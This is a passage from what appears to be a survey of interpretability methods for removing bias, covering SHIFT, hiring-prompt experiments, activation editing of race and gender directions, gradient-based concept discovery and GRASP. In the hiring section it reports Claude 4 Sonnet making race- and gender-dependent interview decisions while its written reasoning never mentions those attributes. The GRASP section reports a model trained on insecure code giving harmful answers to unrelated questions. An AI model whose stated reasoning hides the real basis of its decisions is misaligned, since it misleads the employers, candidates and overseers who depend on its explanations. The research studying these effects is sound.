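For the original SHIFT experiment this is (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86. A faster version of the test needs no reviewer, because it picks the features that best predict the unwanted attribute. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for autoencoders, selects features automatically in a similar way. People and a language model checked the selected features and found that they matched the intended concepts. But selecting features automatically in this way requires labels for the unwanted attribute, so it loses what made SHIFT interesting, which was that it worked without those labels.

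The best way to select features may also depend on the bias. Shan and Mueller (2025) removed features from Gemma-2-9B to reduce stereotypes about people's professions and education. Removing features chosen for their effect on the output worked better for race and gender stereotypes about professions, while removing features chosen by correlation worked better for stereotypes about education. The model could still recognise which group a name suggested, so reducing these stereotypes did not require removing all knowledge of the group.

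### Anti-bias instructions in realistic hiring prompts

An employer who uses a general-purpose language model to screen resumes can tell it not to discriminate, which is easier than editing the model's features. Earlier studies found that such instructions almost eliminated bias by race and gender. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether this held for prompts more like those a real employer would write.

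The researchers took real resumes from people in information technology and changed only the signs of race and gender, such as the name. Every prompt contained one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a short reminder of the law to a detailed statement of fairness principles. With simple prompts, the open models they tested had gaps in interview rates of no more than about 2 percentage points. The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. The gap for Mistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model, rose from 2 points to 11. With a description of Meta, three commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points.

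Gaps reached 12 points across the experiments and consistently favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. They were about as large when the researchers deleted the language about diversity from Meta's description, which they had suspected was responsible. Small changes to the prompt had effects an employer could not easily have predicted. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the racial gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

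The models' explanations did not reveal their bias. In one scenario, Claude 4 Sonnet chose to interview Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often, and its decision on 63 resumes depended on the candidate's race or gender. Its written reasoning did not mention race or gender for any of those resumes.

### Editing race and gender directions

Karvonen and Marks then changed the activations of four open models instead of the prompt. Their method assumes that a model represents an attribute such as race largely as a direction in its activations. For each attribute and each layer, it works as follows:

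1. Run the model on short invented scenarios that differ in the attribute, and calculate the average activations r₊ and r₋ for the two groups.
2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each number in the result by its standard deviation, and scale the result to length 1. This gives the direction u.
3. Find the midpoint between the two groups along this direction, where ⟨r, u⟩ measures how far r extends in the direction u:

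b = ½ × (⟨r₊, u⟩ + ⟨r₋, u⟩)

4. When the model reads a resume, move every activation v to the midpoint for both race and gender:

v′ = v − (⟨v, u_race⟩ − b_race) × u_race − (⟨v, u_gender⟩ − b_gender) × u_gender

Consider only race, and suppose that resumes with white-sounding names average 3 along the race direction and resumes with Black-sounding names average 1, so the midpoint is 2. If one applicant's activation is at 2.8, the edit subtracts 0.8 times the direction, and if another's is at 0.9, it adds 1.1 times the direction. Both end at 2, so later layers can no longer distinguish the applicants along that direction. Setting both to zero would also make them equal, but it could produce activations unlike any the model normally has. In early trials, it left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

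The edit reduced every gap to less than 2.5 percentage points, and most to less than 1. It also worked against a proxy that the researchers had not used to find the directions. They removed the names from resumes and added membership of the alumni network of either a historically Black college, such as Morehouse, or a mostly white one, such as Emory. The models favoured applicants from the Black colleges, and the edit largely removed this preference. A college can also signal prestige or region, but an edit based on race probably would not remove a preference for those.

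The side effects were small for most models. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small and 0.5 for Gemma-2, but by 3.7 for the smaller Gemma-3 model. When the prompts had not caused bias, average acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8 points.

Designers who use this method do not have to list proxies, but they must name the attribute and supply examples of both groups. Karvonen and Marks edited only race (Black or white) and gender (male or female), so their edit was not designed to prevent discrimination by age or disability, for example. The method also requires access to the model's activations, so an employer could not apply it to a commercial model that returns only text. The experiments left out the detailed job descriptions that real employers would normally include, and the findings with company descriptions suggest that adding job descriptions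 could change the results.

### Using mistakes to find an unwanted direction

Two methods published in 2026 try to find the direction without a name or label for the bias. Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, do this for image classifiers that have already finished training. They need a set of images with the correct class labels but no record of backgrounds, gender or any other attribute:

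1. Cut the images that the model assigns to a class into patches, and split the patches' activations into about ten concepts. Each concept can only be absent or present to some degree, never negative.
2. Collect the model's mistakes for that class, both the members it missed and the images it wrongly included.
3. For each mistake, calculate a change in the activations that would move the model towards the right answer.
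4. Record which concepts this change adds or removes.

They expect a missed waterbird to show a bird but no water, so the correction should add water. An image that the model wrongly calls a waterbird probably shows water, so the correction should remove it. The score of a concept is

½ × [(share of missed images where the correction adds it) + (share of wrongly included images where the correction removes it)]

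after subtracting any changes in the opposite direction. The researchers treat a concept with a score above 0.55 as a likely bias and subtract it from the activations whenever the model classifies a new image. The model's parameters stay the same.

The table shows how this affected the group for which the model did worst:

| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.9% | 43.4% |
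| Random concepts removed | 43.7% | 45.4% |
| High-scoring concepts removed | 63.8% | 53.8% |

The new method improved on the original model but remained 23 to 35 percentage points behind JTT, group DRO and last-layer retraining, which all use group labels and retrain at least part of the model. Part of the difference on Waterbirds may come from the new method's smaller network. But Vitry and colleagues chose their Waterbirds settings after measuring how much background each concept contained. Designers who did not know about the background could not have done this. CelebA is a fairer test of discovery because they reused the same settings there, and the gain on CelebA was smaller.

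On CelebA, the high-scoring concepts matched gender only weakly. An automatic labelling program described them with words such as "hair", "eyebrow" and "lip". The researchers suggest that information about gender is spread over the whole face, so several features each carry some of it but no single patch captures it. Removing the concepts still helped the worst group. But a reviewer who saw only pictures of hair might not have realised that they were related to gender, especially in a model meant to recognise hair colour.

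The method lowered worst-group accuracy on coloured digits from 31.2% to between 15.0% and 30.4%, depending on which images the researchers used to find the concepts. They suspect the network had mixed colour and shape so closely that removing one damaged the other.

Like JTT, this method assumes that the model's mistakes come from the unwanted pattern. In the earlier example of 800 borrowers, it could therefore make the same error as JTT, removing income and keeping district.

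### Using weight changes to find an unwanted direction

Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, look for the direction in the changes that further training makes to a language model's parameters. Their method, GRASP, trains the model twice:

1. Train the model normally on the new data and record how each affected matrix of parameters changes.
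2. Find the strongest single pattern in each change. It consists of a direction v that the matrix responds to in its input and a direction u that it adds to its output.
3. Discard the trained model and start again from the original. At each training step, remove the part of the gradient g that would strengthen this pattern:

g′ = g − ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩ × uvᵀ

The strongest pattern is the spurious one only under certain assumptions. Every training example has to push the model towards the spurious behaviour in the same direction, while the intended task has to consist of many different parts that push in different directions. The spurious push also has to be much stronger than the average push from the task. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues argue that it will be when the correlation would surprise the original model. With plenty of data, they prove that

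match ≥ 1 − 2 × (size of task push) / (size of spurious push × √r)

where a match of 1 means that the method has found the spurious pattern exactly, and r is the number of equally strong parts in the task. If the spurious push is ten times as large as the task's and the task has 25 parts, the match is at least 0.96. If the pushes are equally large and the task has four parts, the bound is zero and guarantees nothing.

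In one experiment, researchers trained a small language model on 3,407 Reddit posts about personal finance, of which 70% leaned politically to the right and the rest were neutral. They then asked it about topics such as immigration and gun control. Normal training raised the probability of a right-leaning answer from 33.6% to 47.3%, while GRASP raised it less than half as much, to 39.7%. The model trained with GRASP also gave better financial advice, scoring 0.99 out of 5 compared with 0.77 after normal training. But the model had scored 1.69 before either kind of training, so both methods made it worse at the intended task.

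In another experiment, a larger model learned to write insecure code, which can also cause a model to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. After normal training, the model gave such answers 4.0% of the time. GRASP reduced this to zero while keeping 98% of the model's performance on the coding task. A version that found the direction from labelled answers reduced the rate to 0.6% after one pass through the data, but the rate rose to 3.3% after two. Unlike Vitry and colleagues' method, GRASP therefore did no worse than the supervised alternatives in this test.

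Neither experiment concerned discrimination, where the assumption about surprise may fail. A model pretrained on large amounts of ordinary text already associates nurses with women, so biographies that repeat the association would not surprise it much. The task itself might then produce the strongest pattern, and GRASP would suppress part of the task instead. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest that designers inspect the pattern and use their knowledge of the subject to decide whether to remove it. Even when GRASP finds the right pattern, it only prevents training from strengthening that pattern, so a prejudice the model acquired during pretraining would remain.
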